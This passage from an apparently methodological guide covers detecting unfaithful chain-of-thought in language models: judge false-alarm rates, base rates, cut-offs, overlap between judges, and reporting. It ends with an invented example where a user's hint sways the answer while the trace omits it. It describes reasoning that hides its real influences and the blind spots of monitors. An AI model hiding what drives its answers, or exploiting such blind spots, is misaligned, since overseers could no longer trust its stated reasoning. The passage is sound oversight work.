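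| Base rate | DeepSeek-V3.1: flags that are right | DeepSeek-V3.1: unflagged traces that are unfaithful | o4-mini: flags that are right | o4-mini: unflagged traces that are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.4% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 1.8% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 74% | 90% | 18% | 96% | 20% |

These judges' rates come from planted errors in single steps of maths solutions, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. Natural unfaithfulness is harder to spot. On Qwen's LogiQA traces, reconstructed counts show that the whole-trace judge caught 21 of 32 unfaithful traces and wrongly flagged 12 of 64 faithful ones. At those rates, about 16% of flags would be right if 5% of traces were unfaithful.

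A flag that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because 14% is well above the 5% threshold in the reviewer example, while the rate of unfaithfulness among unflagged traces is far below it. But such a flag doesn't by itself justify calling a trace unfaithful.

DeepSeek-V3.1's slightly higher catch rate matters little here. At a 5% base rate, the model would catch about 1.35 more unfaithful traces per 1,000 traces than o4-mini, but it would also raise 182 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 135 times as bad as a false alarm. Mittal and Arike also found that the difference in catch rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.090).

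The tester seldom knows the base rate in advance. One estimate comes from correcting the share of traces the judge flags:

*b* = (share flagged - *f*) / (*c* - *f*).

If o4-mini flags 15% of a batch, this gives (0.150 - 0.104) / (0.920 - 0.104), or 5.6%. But if its false-alarm rate on these traces is 14% rather than 10.4%, the estimate drops to 1.3%. Labelling a random sample is safer, though it takes many traces. Finding 10 unfaithful traces among 200 gives a base rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%.

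### Setting a cut-off

A detector that returns a score needs a cut-off, which the tester should choose on one set of labelled traces and test on another. Traces that answer the same question should be in the same set. FINE-CoT has nearly four traces per question, so splitting the traces at random would let a trained detector learn from questions it is later tested on.

The tester should first check the direction of the signal. If the AUROC on the first set is clearly below 0.5, as it was for the step-removal score, the tester may reverse the signal, but should trust the reversal only if the second set confirms it. The direction may also need checking for each model. Angdembay and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.29 for the two open models when they used the step-removal score as intended, so reversing it would help much more for the second model.

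Suppose the first set has 30 unfaithful and 70 faithful traces, and a judge scores each from 0 to 100. The tester considers three cut-offs and decides that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors per 1,000 traces, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5.

| Flag scores of | Unfaithful traces caught | Faithful traces flagged | Cost if 30% are unfaithful | Cost if 5% are unfaithful |
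|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 27 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 500 | 500 |
| 70 or more | 21 of 30 | 10 of 70 | 550 | 211 |
| 80 or more | 15 of 30 | 4 of 70 | 790 | 179 |

The lowest cut-off minimises expected loss when 30% of traces are unfaithful, as in the labelled set, but the highest does so when only 5% are. A tester who tunes a cut-off on a set with many unfaithful traces and then applies it to a batch with few will get far too many false alarms. Choosing the cut-off with the best F1 causes the same problem.

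Small samples make these figures rough. Flagging 4 of 70 faithful traces gives a false-alarm rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 14%. At a base rate of 5%, and taking the 50% catch rate as exact, the share of flags that are correct could be from 16% to 54%. Labelling more *faithful* traces is therefore particularly useful when unfaithful ones are rare.

A judge's scores may also be coarser than its scale allows. In Angdembay and colleagues' study, 98% of the judge's scores were 0, 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 or 100. Any cut-off between 30 and 70 would have given almost the same verdicts.

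A tester who knows the right answers should measure catch rates and false alarms separately for traces with right and wrong answers, because detectors do worse on wrong ones. They should also compare the precision in each group with the share of its traces that are unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues report that the reversed step-removal score had an average precision (precision averaged over the possible cut-offs) of 0.37 on right answers, where 20% of traces were unfaithful. On wrong answers it was higher, at 0.57, but 54% of those traces were unfaithful, so the score was barely better than picking traces at random. If the right answers for a new batch are unknown, the tester can't tell which group's rates apply to a given trace and should report both.

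Leaving borderline traces undecided will usually make the remaining verdicts more accurate, but it can leave many traces without a verdict. The detector that Mohammad and colleagues designed for stability left 51% of traces undecided, and its reliability did not differ significantly from that of a simple ensemble of detectors that decided the same share of traces (p = 0.21). Averaging repeated runs is therefore worth trying before building anything more complicated.

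### When two tests disagree

Two tests can give different verdicts on a trace without contradicting each other. A judge may pass a trace even though removing a remark from the prompt changes the answer, because the steps can be sound while the trace omits the remark. If a judge finds a gap in the trace but planting a mistake in it changes the answer, the model may be using a trace that leaves out some of its reasoning. In both cases, reporting the two findings separately is more informative than averaging them into one score.

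Two tests really conflict when they address the same suspicion but give opposing results. For example, a flat answer-tracing curve may suggest that the model had already settled on its answer, while a mistake planted in the reasoning changes the answer in most runs. The tester can then check each test for its sign of failure, repeat the runs and see whether the question is easy for the model. If both tests still look sound, the right verdict is "undetermined". A majority vote would mostly reflect how many tests of each kind the tester ran.

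### When agreement adds little

Agreement is worth most when the tests tend to make different mistakes. Mittal and Arike suggest that their three judges' errors are complementary, but the counts implied by their percentages show that this depends on the pair. Out of 450 planted errors, o4-mini missed 36. GPT-4.1 missed at least 23 of the same 36, or 64%, although it missed only 17% of errors overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed nine of them. After o4-mini has passed a step, a pass from GPT-4.1 therefore adds less reassurance than one from DeepSeek-V3.1. (GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, which may or may not be the reason.)

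Overlap between the judges' false alarms also matters. On these counts, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 both flagged 399 of the 450 errors, or 89%. Suppose a tester acts only when both judges flag a trace, and 5% of traces are unfaithful. If the judges' false alarms are independent, both will flag about 3% of faithful traces, and 60% of the joint flags will be correct. If DeepSeek-V3.1 also flags every faithful trace that o4-mini flags, only 31% will be correct, which is no better than using o4-mini alone. Running both judges on the labelled faithful traces would show how much their false alarms overlap.

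Extra tests don't help when they all miss the same difference. Ten judges that read only the text can't tell the two jacket models apart any better than one. Mohammad and colleagues prove a similar limit for tests that rely on interventions. If a faithful model and an unfaithful one respond identically to every edit, no detector that uses only those responses can distinguish them. More edits help only if the two models would respond differently to at least one of them.

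Combining different kinds of evidence, as Angdembay and colleagues did with a judge and a probe, is more promising.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how much weight the verdict can bear. A report should state:

- the specific finding, such as "the trace omits a remark that changed the answer", before any general label like "unfaithful"
- the exact model version, its sampling settings and the full prompt
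- the text of every edit or judge prompt, with the number of runs, the controls, the margins of error and, if several classifiers read the traces, the range of their results
- the direction of the signal and the cut-off, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing the results
- the source and release of the labels, the assumed base rate, and the catch and false-alarm rates, split by right and wrong answers where possible
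- how many traces were undecided or failed to produce a usable result, and how the tester counted them
- which influences the tests did not cover.

Angdembay and colleagues set a good example for reporting a judge model. They print the prompt, name the dated version of GPT-4o-mini they used, and state that all 1,303 replies were usable.

### A verdict on the jacket trace

Suppose the batch contains the four-step jacket trace ending in answer B (66), and the user's prompt included "I think it's B". The tester suspects a hidden cue and can both query the model and edit its reasoning. Before starting, they decide to report an omission only if the trace doesn't mention the remark and the remark raises the chance that the model answers B by at least 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. The results below are invented.

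| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the full prompt and the trace | No faulty step and no mention of the remark | The arithmetic is sound, but the trace omits the remark |
| 50 runs with the remark and 50 without | B in 40 and 15 | The remark raises the chance of B by 50 points (interval 33 to 67) |
| 50 runs with a neutral sentence instead | B in 16 | An extra sentence alone has little effect |
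| 20 runs with "10% of 60 is 8" as step 3, and 20 with the correct step | B in 6 and 18; C in 12 of the edited runs | The model usually follows the written step |

The whole examination takes one judge call and 190 generations. The result meets the tester's rule for reporting an omission.

The planted mistake seems to suggest the opposite, because the answer depended on the steps. Both results can hold because the remark seems to affect which method the model writes down, and the model then follows that method to its answer. In most runs without the remark, the model subtracts the 10% tax from the 25% discount, takes 15% off the price and gets 68, which is option C. With the remark, it usually applies the two percentages in turn and gets 66.

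The remark's effect on this particular trace is still uncertain. By the formula for hint tests, it made the difference in 62.5% of the runs that included it and ended in B, with a rough 95% interval from 41% to 76%. The tester's verdict could read:

> This trace is probably unfaithful by omission. The user's remark "I think it's B" raised the chance of B from 30% to 80%, and the trace does not mention it. The remark probably changed the answer in this trace (estimated probability 62.5%, interval 41% to 76%). The four steps are correct. In reruns with step 3 changed, the answer usually changed to match, so there is no evidence that the model wrote the steps merely to justify B. However, reruns cannot show how the model used the steps the first time. The tests did not cover other cues in the prompt.
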